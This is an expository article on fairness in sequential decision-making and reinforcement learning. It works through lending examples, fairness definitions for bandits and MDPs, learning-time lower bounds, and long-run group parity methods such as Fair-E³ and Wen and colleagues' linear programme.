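# Fairness in reinforcement learning when the environment changes over time

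## Why fairness changes when decisions change the world

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Research on its fairness studies how those decisions distribute benefits and harms among the people they affect. Most work on fair machine learning considers single decisions about a fixed set of people, such as which of this year's applicants get a loan. But loans, job offers and police patrols change the people and places that later decisions affect. A bank's lending rule can therefore treat two groups alike at first but very differently over ten years. A rule that looks unequal at first can also bring the groups closer together over time.

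Researchers date the field to 2016 or 2017, depending on which paper they count. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, introduced fairness to bandits, the simplest kind of sequential problem. The same four researchers and Shahin Jabbari then took up the general case in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), where they wrote that they were initiating its study. Reuel and Ma (2024), in a survey with the same main title, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, put the start at 2017, when the Jabbari paper appeared at a conference. A related literature covers "long-term fairness", meaning fairness over a period in which decisions change the population. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, trace it to work on pipelines, in which a firm first picks candidates from a pool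 and then hires from among them.

### Agents, states and rewards

The usual example is a bank that lends to two groups of people with different credit scores. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) introduced it, and many later papers reuse it. The bank's lending program is the agent. At each step it observes a state, which consists of the applicants with their scores and group membership. It takes an action, approving or refusing, and collects a reward, the bank's profit or loss. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, it uses to pick an action in each state.

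A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these pieces in one model. It has states, actions, a rule for rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state records them. This condition can conflict with fairness, since people often judge a decision by who got what before.

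Rewards arrive over many steps, and the agent adds them up using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a profit of $100 five rounds from now counts as about $59 today. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted total that follows from one choice:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, r₀ is the immediate reward, and E is the expected value. Jabbari and colleagues explain why r₀ is not enough to judge whether an action is fair. A firm can keep hiring from the applicant pool it knows, which is good for productivity this year. Or it can try applicants with other backgrounds, accept lower productivity in the short run, and end up with a stronger pool. A fairness rule that judged each action by its immediate reward would forbid the firm from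 trying those applicants.

An MDP with only one state is called a bandit. The agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with an unknown average reward, and its pick does not change its later options. In a contextual bandit, the agent first sees information about each arm, such as a loan application. Joseph and colleagues studied this version, with a lender choosing each round among applicants, one from each of several populations. The lender has to learn who repays, but in this model its loans do not affect future applicants.

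### Two tests for a single decision

Two tests from the single-decision literature keep coming back. Both are decision-level criteria, meaning that they apply to the decisions themselves and not to what happens to people afterwards. Demographic parity holds when the bank approves the same share of each group:

Pr(approve | group A) = Pr(approve | group B)

Equality of opportunity holds when, among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group:

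Pr(approve | would repay, group A) = Pr(approve | would repay, group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equality of opportunity partly because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A bank can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. When the groups repay at different rates, parity also prevents a bank from approving exactly the people who would repay, even if it could predict them perfectly. Equality of opportunity always allows this, but it is hard to apply in practice because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

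Hardt and colleagues assume a single joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes, which contains everything needed to check either test. Neither formula includes time, so both tests describe one decision on one population and don't measure how that decision changes the population.

### One lender, two rounds

Liu and colleagues quantified the lending example using a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They estimated how likely people at each score were to repay, and assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repaying and falls by 150 after defaulting.

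A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, one of the settings Liu and colleagues tried, the bank expects a profit only if that chance exceeds four fifths. Between these two thresholds, a loan helps the borrower on average but loses the bank money. Below two thirds, it hurts both on average.

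Suppose group A has 100 loan applicants, 20 with a credit score of 700 and 80 with a score of 550. Group B has 400 applicants, 240 with a score of 700 and 160 with a score of 550. In both groups, 90% of people at 700 would repay a loan, as would 60% of people at 550. A bank that wants only profit lends to everyone at 700 and nobody else, so it lends to 20% of group A and 60% of group B. In group A, 18 borrowers repay and rise to 775, while 2 default and drop to 550, which raises the group's average score from 580 to 590.5. The same score changes raise group B's average from 640 to 671.5. The gap between the groups' averages grows from 60 points to 81, even though the bank used the same cutoff for everyone.

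Now suppose the bank must respect demographic parity. Group B is four times as large, so raising group A's approval rate to 60% costs the bank less than cutting group B's to 20%. It approves the same 20 people in group A and adds 40 of the 80 at 550. (Equality of opportunity would take it a little further, to about 66 approvals.) Of the 40 extra borrowers, 24 repay and climb to 625, while 16 default and fall to 400. Group A then looks like this when it comes back for round two:

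| Score | At the start | After lending for profit | After equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 775 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 700 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 550 | 80 | 82 | 42 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Average | 580 | 590.5 | 584.5 |

Suppose the bank must approve equal shares in round two, whatever it did in round one, and that 75% of people at 625 repay and 95% at 775. Its best equal rate is now 54%, because that is the share of group B at 775. In group A, it must approve the 18 people at 775 and 36 others. If the bank lent for profit in round one, all 36 come from the people at 550. If it approved equal shares in round one, 24 of them come from the people at 625, which halves its expected loss on the 36 loans. But equal approvals in round one also left 16 people at 400, whom the bank will now refuse under either rule, and made group A's average six points lower than lending for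 profit would have. Liu and colleagues found that such rules can push a disadvantaged group's average below where it started.

Scores capture little of what happens to people, and in the model, a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the two outcomes of a loan more concretely. The loan may pay for professional training and lead to a raise, or it may become burdensome debt. In both cases, the applicant then faces the same policy again.

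Repeating a fairness test in every round does not guarantee fairness over time either. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes a Google toolkit that simulates the lending problem over many steps, and reports that equality of opportunity at each step did not produce equality over the whole run. For example, suppose that in year one the bank approves 50% of the applicants who would repay, and in year two it approves 80%, with the same rates for both groups. Each group has 100 applicants who would repay. If 80 of group A's apply in year one and 80 of group B's apply in year two, with the rest applying in the other year, the approval rates over both years are 56% for group A and 74% for group B.

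In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan (2023) concludes that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as perpetuate or reinforce it.

### Four kinds of change

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the problem settings in this literature are hard to separate. In the lender example, it helps to distinguish four kinds of change, because a fairness guarantee must meet different requirements under each.

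The agent's actions change the state, as when a borrower repays a loan and her score rises by 75 points. An ordinary MDP already includes this kind of change. Its transition table stays the same as the scores change, so a repayment adds as many points in round fifty as in round one. The agent can therefore plan for the effects of its own loans, and it doesn't need to know the table in advance. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) recommend reinforcement learning for such problems because the agent can learn by interacting with an unknown environment, whereas classical optimisation needs a complete description of the environment first.

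The population reacts to the policy, an effect known as performativity. For example, people in a group that the bank keeps refusing may stop applying, as they do in the lending model in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026). The same action in the same state can then have different consequences under different policies, so the transition table changes when the bank changes its policy. The bank cannot observe people's willingness to apply, so it cannot restore fixed rules by adding that willingness to the state. Palit and colleagues argue that a full fix would require including the policy itself in the state.

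The rules can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the policy. In a recession, for example, people with a score of 700 default more often, whatever the bank has done. Liu and colleagues limited their model to a single round partly because background economic variables might outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods.

Finally, the agent itself may change, even if the rules of the environment stay the same. Engineers may retrain it or give it a new tool, or it may revise its own memory and procedures while in use. Any learning agent changes to some degree, and Jabbari and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a policy that depends on the whole history so far. This makes fairness harder to test, because a test before deployment examines a policy that the bank may no longer be using a year later. Applicants may also react differently to a changed agent, so the kinds of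 change can compound.

A proof that a policy is fair in an MDP with fixed rules accounts for how repayments change scores, but it may not hold if applicants give up, a recession begins or the model is retrained.

"Exogenous feedback" is easily confused with "exogenous drift". *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "exogenous feedback" for a domain's shift in response to the deployed system, which is the population's reaction to the policy. Exogenous drift is nearly the opposite, a change the agent did not cause.

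### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what fairness should require when decisions have such consequences. Some apply a rule to each decision. Joseph and colleagues consider it unfair to favour a worse applicant over a better one. Jabbari and colleagues extend this idea to MDPs by requiring that, in any state, the agent give one action a higher probability than another only if the first action has a higher Q-value. A bank could fully comply with this rule while the gap between groups A and B kept growing.

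Those who want equal group outcomes aim to close the gap between groups. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, propose that different groups should receive approximately the same expected discounted reward. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier imposed demographic parity as a constraint on the policy in an MDP.

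Under the welfare position, the agent maximises a welfare function, which combines everyone's returns into one score and usually gives more weight to the worse off. Reuel and Ma describe versions built on three requirements. Impartiality means treating identical parties identically. Equity means that moving some reward from a better-off party to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged, counts as an improvement. Efficiency means choosing a result that everyone prefers when there is one, which rules out achieving equality by giving everybody nothing. A welfare function that scored each borrower separately and put most of its weight on the worst off would count the 16 people at 400 heavily, even though group A's average went up.

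## Fairness as a rule on every choice the learner makes

A learning agent makes bad decisions before it makes good ones, and in lending or hiring those bad decisions harm people. An applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses in its first month gains nothing from the better policy it finds a year later. This is the main argument for requiring fairness in every round, including those before the agent knows who repays. Jabbari and colleagues point out that learning can be lengthy or even continual. If it never ends, the agent judges everyone while it is still learning. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues considered the ethics of systems that autonomously experiment on people an urgent question, because such systems affect infrastructure such as transport and health.

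In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) used a simulation to count how many people an ordinary learning algorithm mistreats. Ten applicants arrived in each of 10,000 rounds, and the algorithm could accept any number of them. It was a version of UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that estimates a range for each applicant's quality and acts on the top of the range. This version accepted everyone whose range reached above zero. An applicant counted as mistreated if the algorithm rejected them while accepting someone of lower expected quality in the same round. The algorithm mistreated nearly 400 applicants per run, averaged over 100 runs. That is less than half a percent of the 100,000 applicants, so a company that checked only the algorithm's average performance would probably miss them.

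In a second simulation, 80 to 95% of applicants came from a majority group, and the algorithm mistreated the majority more often. It had less data on applicants like those in the minority, so their ranges were wider and more often reached above zero. A rule against favouring worse applicants would remove this advantage, so it doesn't always help the minority.

Jabbari and colleagues object to allowing a few unfair rounds in exchange for faster learning, because it is unclear how to do this without permitting discrimination against an equally small group. If 1% of rounds may be unfair, for example, all of them could fall on a group that makes up 1% of applicants. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) accepts some unfair rounds but limits their number. It requires that similar people get similar treatment, and the learner has to find out from feedback who counts as similar.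 With k options per round and d features for each, its algorithm breaks this rule by more than a margin ε in at most about k²d² log(d/ε) rounds. This limit stays the same however long the algorithm runs, but it doesn't determine which people are treated unfairly.

### Equal chances until the data settle it

In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph and colleagues wrote the every-round demand as a rule for bandits. Let μᵢ be the expected reward from choosing applicant i, and pᵢ the probability that the agent chooses her in a given round. Then

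pᵢ > pⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ

for every pair of applicants in every round. The learner may fail at this with a small probability δ over the whole run. Applicants of equal quality must have equal chances. A learner that can't yet tell which of two applicants is better might be looking at equals, so it has to give them equal chances too.

A bank that knew every μ would choose the best applicant and break ties at random, which is both fair and as profitable as possible. Joseph and colleagues showed that the rule lowers profit because the bank has to learn μ while following it.

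Their algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each arm, a range that very probably contains its true average reward. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into three classes, with intervals of 0.70 to 0.80 for class 1, 0.62 to 0.72 for class 2 and 0.55 to 0.65 for class 3. Classes 1 and 2 overlap, so they might be equal and must have equal chances. The same goes for classes 2 and 3. All three classes therefore get a chance of one third, even though the bank can be confident that class 1 is better than class 3. Once more data separate the intervals, FairBandits drops the worse classes for good. (This is only safe if average rewards stay fixed, which later work on fair bandits with drifting rewards doesn't assume.)

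With k arms, UCB starts to do clearly better than random choice after a number of rounds proportional to k, while FairBandits needs a number proportional to k³. For 100 classes of applicant, ignoring constants, that is 100 rounds for UCB and a million for FairBandits. In the worst case, any fair algorithm needs about k³ rounds. The proof uses arms whose average rewards lie about 1/(3k) apart, with neighbouring arms sometimes exactly equal. Detecting a gap that small takes about k² observations of an arm, and the learner has to play all k arms evenly in the meantime, so it needs about k³ rounds in total.

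When the agent also sees an application for each arm, the number of rounds a fair learner needs depends on how applications relate to repayment. If the relation is linear, a polynomial number is enough. If people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving history and no earlier default, a fair learner may need a number of rounds exponential in the number of attributes, while an ordinary learner's total loss grows only in proportion to that number. Joseph and colleagues derived this from an equivalence between fair learning and "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which an algorithm must either predict accurately or output "I don't know".

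In their second paper, Joseph and colleagues dropped the assumption that exactly one applicant from each group arrives per round, and obtained much better guarantees for linear problems. They also found that if the options form a continuous circle, a fair learner may have to choose at random forever.

### From immediate reward to Q-values

Jabbari and colleagues measure an action's quality in an MDP by its Q-value, so a firm may still invest in an unfamiliar applicant pool. They write L(s, a, h) for the probability that the learner picks action a in state s after history h. Each of their three definitions applies to all states, rounds and pairs of actions a and a′, and must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

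Exact fairness carries the bandit rule over. A better action must be at least as likely as a worse one:

Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a′) ⇒ L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

Approximate-choice fairness allows a tolerance α in the probabilities. The learner may favour a worse action, but only slightly:

Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a′) ⇒ L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h) − α

Approximate-action fairness puts the tolerance on the Q-values. The learner may favour a worse action as strongly as it likes, provided the action is at most α worse:

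Q(s, a) > Q(s, a′) + α ⇒ L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

Suppose a firm can recruit from three pools with Q-values of 8.0, 7.9 and 5.0. The table shows which recruiting policies each definition allows.

| Chance of recruiting from pools 1, 2 and 3 | Exact | Approximate-choice, α = 0.1 | Approximate-action, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
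| 37%, 43%, 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | No | No | Yes |
| 40%, 27%, 33% | No | Yes | No |

Under approximate-action fairness, the firm can ignore pool 1 completely because pool 2 is nearly as good, but it can't favour pool 3 over pool 2 even slightly. The difference matters because only this definition avoids the longest learning times described below. Reuel and Ma's survey attributes the faster learning to relaxing the requirement on probabilities, but in the original paper it comes from relaxing the requirement on quality.

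### The chain of states

Jabbari and colleagues proved that exact fairness can make learning extremely slow. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of n states. The action "right" moves it one state forward, or keeps it in place if it is already in the last state, and "left" returns it to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 per step except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1.

If the last state gives a reward of 1, the agent should always go right. If it gives 0.5, nothing the agent does affects its reward, so left and right have equal Q-values everywhere and a fair agent must choose them with equal probability. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state, so until then a fair agent must choose left and right with equal probability at every step.

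To reach the end from the first state, the coin must come up "right" n − 1 times in a row. Let Eₘ be the average number of steps this takes for m rights. After m − 1 rights the agent takes one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to the start:

Eₘ = Eₘ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₘ, and so Eₘ = 2Eₘ₋₁ + 2

With E₀ = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, or 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 2 in general, so the average for a chain of n states is 2ⁿ − 2 steps. With 20 states, that is 1,048,574 steps, while an agent free to go right every time arrives in 19. If each state has three actions and only one leads forward, the fair agent's average rises to about 1.7 billion steps.

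Approximate-choice fairness helps only a little. With α = 0.1, the agent may go right 55% of the time. This cuts the average for 20 states and two actions to about 190,000 steps, but the average still grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The theorems generalize this to n states and k actions. An exactly fair algorithm can need on the order of kⁿ steps to come close to the performance of the best policy, and an approximate-choice fair one can need on the order of (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ. Standard algorithms without a fairness rule need a number of steps polynomial in n. These are worst-case results, and the chain is an unusually hard case because one wrong move undoes all progress. A fair learner would do much better in an environment where random choices soon reach every state.

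Approximate-action fairness removes the exponential dependence on n. The agent no longer has to choose actions with equal Q-values with equal probability, and it can disregard rewards so far in the future that they change today's Q-values by less than α. But the number of steps can still grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Roughly, 1/(1 − γ) is how many steps ahead rewards matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

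Jabbari and colleagues prove this with the same chain, but going right is never the worse choice there, so a modified chain shows the reason more clearly. Suppose the first state gives a reward of 0.5, the last gives either 0 or 1, and the states in between give none. Going right is now a mistake if the last reward is 0 and the best choice if it is 1. As long as the difference in Q-values exceeds α in both cases, the agent must choose between its two actions with equal probability until it reaches the end. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this holds for chains of up to six states, where reaching the end takes 62 steps on average. With γ = 0.99, it holds for up to 52 states, where the average is about 4.5 quadrillion steps. A higher γ gives distant rewards more weight, so the agent has to learn about states further away before it may favour either action, and random choices rarely reach those states.

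### How Fair-E³ learns

Jabbari and colleagues also give an algorithm, Fair-E³, that satisfies approximate-action fairness and learns in a number of steps polynomial in everything except 1/(1 − γ). It adapts E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"), an earlier algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. It works as follows:

1. Every state starts as "unknown". In an unknown state, the agent takes H random actions in a row, with all actions equally likely, and records the results. H is the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible.
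2. After enough random runs from a state, the agent marks it as "known". It can then estimate the state's reward, its transition probabilities and the Q-value of every action there.
3. In a known state, the agent builds two simplified models of the environment. Both merge all unknown states into a single state with no exit. In the exploitation model, known states pay their estimated rewards and the merged state pays nothing. In the exploration model, only the merged state pays.
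4. The agent removes from both models every action whose estimated Q-value is more than α below the best in its state. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions satisfies approximate-action fairness, allowing for estimation error.
5. The agent computes the best policy in the exploration model and simulates it. If that policy is likely enough to reach an unknown state soon, the agent follows it. Otherwise, it follows the best policy in the exploitation model.
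6. Whenever the agent enters an unknown state, it abandons its current policy and goes back to random actions.

Most of the extra learning time comes from the random runs. Ordinary E³ can choose its exploratory actions deliberately, and it needs to know only a state's rewards and transitions before it starts planning. Fair-E³ also needs accurate Q-values for every action, since it may not favour one until it knows that no other is much better. With k actions available, a particular sequence of H actions turns up in a random run with probability 1/kᴴ, so the agent needs on the order of kᴴ runs to learn what the best sequence is worth. H grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.1, the paper's formula gives an H of about 44, so with two actions kᴴ is about 18 trillion.

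That makes Fair-E³ more a theoretical result than a usable method. Its designers didn't try to optimise its running time. A better algorithm could cut the other factors but couldn't remove the exponential one, because the lower bound applies to every approximate-action fair algorithm. Jabbari and colleagues left open whether any meaningful notion of fairness allows learning in polynomial time in all respects.

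### Whom the rule protects

The definitions compare actions in the same state, and those actions represent people only if the modeller defines them that way. In the bandit version, each arm is an applicant, so the rule compares applicants. Jabbari and colleagues interpret actions more loosely, as choices or policies that affect individuals, such as which applicants to target.

Suppose a bank considers one applicant at a time and either approves or refuses her. The rule compares only those two choices, not the treatment of different applicants. If two applicants differ only in their group, and approval has the higher Q-value for both, the bank could approve the one from group A with certainty, toss a coin for the one from group B, and satisfy exact fairness both times. Jabbari and colleagues also left open the problem of extending the guarantee across time to cover people who apply on different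 days.

The rule allows unequal treatment even when actions do stand for people. A learner may choose group A's applicant whenever that applicant is better, and pick at random whenever group B's is better. If each group has the better applicant in 50 of 100 rounds, A gets about 75 places and B about 25. Jabbari and colleagues themselves call this a type of "conditional discrimination". They argue that never favouring the worse option is necessary for fairness, but they don't claim it is sufficient, and they say a stricter definition could add to it.

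This is a good defence of their negative results, because if a minimal rule can make learning take exponential time, so can any stricter rule that includes it. It is a poor defence of Fair-E³, as they acknowledge, because the algorithm guarantees only an approximate version of a minimal rule. The rule also requires little of an agent that has finished learning. Choosing at random always satisfies all three definitions, and any optimal policy satisfies approximate-action fairness. The rule therefore mainly protects people whom the agent judges while it is still uncertain.

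### Whose reward counts as merit

"Optimal" here means optimal for the decision-maker. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to fairness definitions that treat the algorithm owner's objective as the standard of merit. They show that an employer who can predict perfectly who is productive, and who aims only to maximise profit, automatically satisfies predictive parity, which holds when the people hired from each group are equally productive on average. The result doesn't cover the Q-value rule, but the objection applies to it too, because a Q-value adds up the decision-maker's own rewards.

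In the lending example, the bank's interests can conflict with the borrower's. A loan with a 60% chance of repayment lowers the borrower's score on average, but the bank still expects a profit if a default costs it only as much as a repaid loan earns. Leaving later rounds aside, approval then has the higher Q-value, so exact fairness requires the bank to approve the loan at least as often as it refuses. If a default costs four times as much, exact fairness forbids the bank from approving a loan with a 75% chance of repayment more often than it refuses, even though the loan would help the borrower on average. A designer could add the borrower's gains to the reward, but the ethical outcome would then depend mostly on that choice.

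Merit can be hard to measure, even by the decision-maker's own standard. Joseph and colleagues assume an accurate mapping from people's features to their true quality, and state that their definition isn't guaranteed to correct past inequities or biased data. Learning a separate mapping for each group helps with some distortions. In college admissions, the learner could give test scores less weight in a wealthy population that pays for tutors. Separate mappings don't help if the reward itself is a biased measure. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) cites research in which merit-based systems reinforced inequality because they relied on flawed proxies, such as using healthcare costs to measure medical need.

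The bandit rule also ranks arms only by their averages. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that it allows a learner to choose a slightly better group every time, even though many members of the other group are better than the people it picks. They give an example with two arms. Arm 1 always pays 1, while arm 2 pays 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The averages are 1 and 0.8, so the learner may always choose arm 1, although arm 2 would have paid more 40% of the time. They propose calibrated fairness, under which the probability of choosing an arm equals the probability that it turns out best:

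p(arm) = Pr(arm has the highest realised reward)

In the example, the learner must choose arm 1 in 60% of rounds and arm 2 in 40%, which lowers its average reward from 1 to 0.92. No learner can meet this standard exactly while it is still finding out what rewards the arms give, so Liu, Radanovic and colleagues measure the total shortfall over time and give an algorithm that limits it. They acknowledge that their objection no longer applies if the agent observes enough about each individual to be certain of their quality. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) takes a related approach to rankings, treating a person's features as noisy signals of merit and letting the remaining uncertainty affect who ranks above whom.

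These alternatives still tie a person's chances to merit. Those who want equal outcomes between groups can reject the rule even as a minimum standard. In the earlier lending example, the bank equalised approval rates by lending to half the people in group A with a score of 550 and to nobody in group B with the same score. The rule forbids this if it compares applicants directly, whereas constraints on group rates at each step can require it. Kasy and Abebe argue that unequal treatment may reduce overall inequality when it compensates for inequality that already exists. On that view, fairness can require favouring an applicant who is no better, or even somewhat worse.

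## Fairness as equal long-run outcomes between groups

People who want equal outcomes between groups add up what each group receives over a period and compare the totals. On this view, a bank may treat similar applicants differently this year if that narrows the gap between the groups later. One argument for comparing totals is that equal rates in every round can still leave unequal rates over the whole run, as the lending simulations showed. Another is that closing a gap in a single round can be very expensive.

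Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as the share of its best possible profit that a bank gives up, in the worst case, to obey a fairness rule. The rule limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the bank has made its loans. They prove that for a single round this share approaches 100% as the permitted gap shrinks to zero, even if the two groups start with almost identical scores.

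The earlier lending example shows how this happens. Lending for profit widened the gap between the groups' average scores from 60 points to 81. Suppose the bank must not let the gap grow. It already lends to everyone in group A with a score of 700, and loans to people with a score of 550 lower their scores on average, so it can only comply by refusing 160 of the 240 people in group B with a score of 700. The refusals don't help anyone in group A, and they cut the bank's expected profit by 62% if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns.

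Over several rounds, the bank can do better by lending to what Jabbari and Wang call "investment candidates", people whose scores a loan would raise on average, but at an immediate loss to the bank. In the example, people at 625 are investment candidates, since 75% of them repay. If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit, a loan to one of them loses 0.25 on average. But three quarters of these borrowers rise to 700, where the next loan earns an average of 0.5, so the bank is ahead after two rounds. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple investment policies keep the price of fairness low in the long run, and they conclude that the conflict between profit and equality comes largely from looking at only one step. Their main model makes this result easier to reach because it excludes loans that earn the bank money while lowering the borrower's score.

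### Demographic parity over a whole run

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019), later retitled *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, uses two reward functions. R(s, a) is the decision-maker's reward, such as a bank's profit, and ρ(s, a) is the individual's benefit, such as a loan, a better score or more wealth. The bank still maximises R, but the fairness constraint applies to ρ. This answers part of the objection that a Q-value counts only the decision-maker's gains.

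A policy satisfies demographic parity in an MDP if the average benefit is the same for people who start in either group:

E[ρ(s, a) | group A] = E[ρ(s, a) | group B]

The average weights each round t, counted from zero, by (1 − γ)γᵗ. If ρ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, both groups must have the same discounted average approval rate, but their rates may differ in any one round. For equality of opportunity, Wen and colleagues compare only the people in each group who are qualified at the start.

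Without a fairness constraint, an agent can find the best policy by choosing the best action in each state separately. The constraint rules this out, because whether the bank may refuse someone in group B now depends on what it does for group A. Wen and colleagues therefore solve for discounted frequencies instead. Let λ(s, a) be the discounted share of all rounds that people spend in state s while the agent takes action a. With γ = 0.5, for example, a borrower who spends the first round at 550 and all later rounds at 625 has a frequency of 0.5 at each score. The problem is then to choose the frequencies that maximise

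Σ λ(s, a)R(s, a)

subject to two sets of constraints. The first keeps the frequencies consistent with the environment, so that people can only be in a state if they started there or moved there:

Σₐ λ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)D(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ λ(s, a)P(s′ | s, a)

Here D is the starting distribution and P gives the transition probabilities. The second is demographic parity, where p is each group's share of the population:

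(1/p_A) Σ λ(s, a)ρ(s, a) over group A's states = (1/p_B) Σ λ(s, a)ρ(s, a) over group B's states

The objective and both constraints are linear in λ, so this is a linear programme, which a computer can solve exactly in polynomial time. To recover the policy, the agent divides λ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s, which gives the probability of action a there. The method needs a finite number of states, a known transition table and people who never change group. (Formally, Wen and colleagues also assume that both groups have the same transition table, though their proof uses only the fixed membership.)

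A fair policy, one that gives both groups the same long-run average benefit, doesn't always exist. In one example, members of one group receive a benefit of 1 in every round after the first, whatever the agent does. The agent can send each member of the other group to a state that always gives a benefit of 0 or to one that always gives 2. Sending them all to the same state makes the groups' averages unequal, but choosing by coin toss for each person makes them equal in expectation. If both states give 0, no policy is fair. When the benefit depends only on the action, as with a loan, a fair policy always exists, since the agent can give everyone the same chance of each action.

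The coin toss also shows that equal group averages can hide large differences between individuals. Half of the second group gets twice as much as anyone in the first, and the other half gets nothing. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which tests both group and individual criteria in simulated hiring and fraud detection, reports that meeting either kind does not necessarily mean meeting the other.

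### Two ways of ignoring dynamics

Wen and colleagues compared their approach with two simpler ones. The optimistic baseline assumes that decisions never change the distribution of states, as in ordinary supervised learning. It checks parity only on the starting population, so its policy can become unfair as scores change. The conservative baseline assumes that the distribution could change in any way, so it must give the same expected benefit in every state. In lending, this means giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, whatever their score. This guarantees parity, but the bank can no longer use what it knows about who will repay.

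Wen and colleagues tested all of these on a simulated bank with parameters estimated partly from FICO credit scores. The bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and raises the estimate after a repayment and lowers it after a default. It also lowers the estimate after a refusal, because people who are turned away may resort to more expensive loans. There are infinitely many possible estimates, so the linear programme doesn't apply. They instead used a search method that simulates many candidate policies, keeps those with a gap of at most 0.1, and draws new candidates near the most profitable of them.

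| Policy | Bank's reward | Demographic parity gap | Bank's reward (equality of opportunity) | Equality of opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, no constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Closing most of the demographic parity gap reduced the bank's reward by only 0.3%, while the conservative policy reduced it by about 4%. But the optimistic baseline did nearly as well as the full method, especially on equality of opportunity, so this is modest evidence that modelling the dynamics helps. Wen and colleagues also set several parameters by hand, including the harm from a refusal, because they had no data on how borrowers change over time.

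### Equal Long-term Benefit Rate

The number of applicants often varies from round to round, and then it matters how a measure combines the rounds. Suppose the bank accepts the following numbers of qualified applicants:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Sum of the two rates | Rate over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 of 10 (10%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 1.0 | 91 of 110 (83%) |
| Group B | 9 of 10 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.0 | 19 of 110 (17%) |

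A measure that adds up the rates finds no difference between the groups, although a qualified member of group A was nearly five times as likely to get a loan. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, therefore add up people first and divide afterwards. They call what a group receives its supply (here, accepted qualified applicants) and what it could have received its demand (all qualified applicants). A group's Long-term Benefit Rate is

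total discounted supply ÷ total discounted demand

and the bias of a policy is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of any groups. With γ = 0.9, the rates in the example are 82% and 18%.

Squaring each round's difference before adding would detect this case, but not one like the earlier two-year example, where the rates were equal each year but the groups applied at different times. In an extreme version from Xu and colleagues, the bank refuses everyone in round one, when 1 member of a blue group and 100 members of a red group apply, and accepts everyone in round two, when the numbers are reversed.

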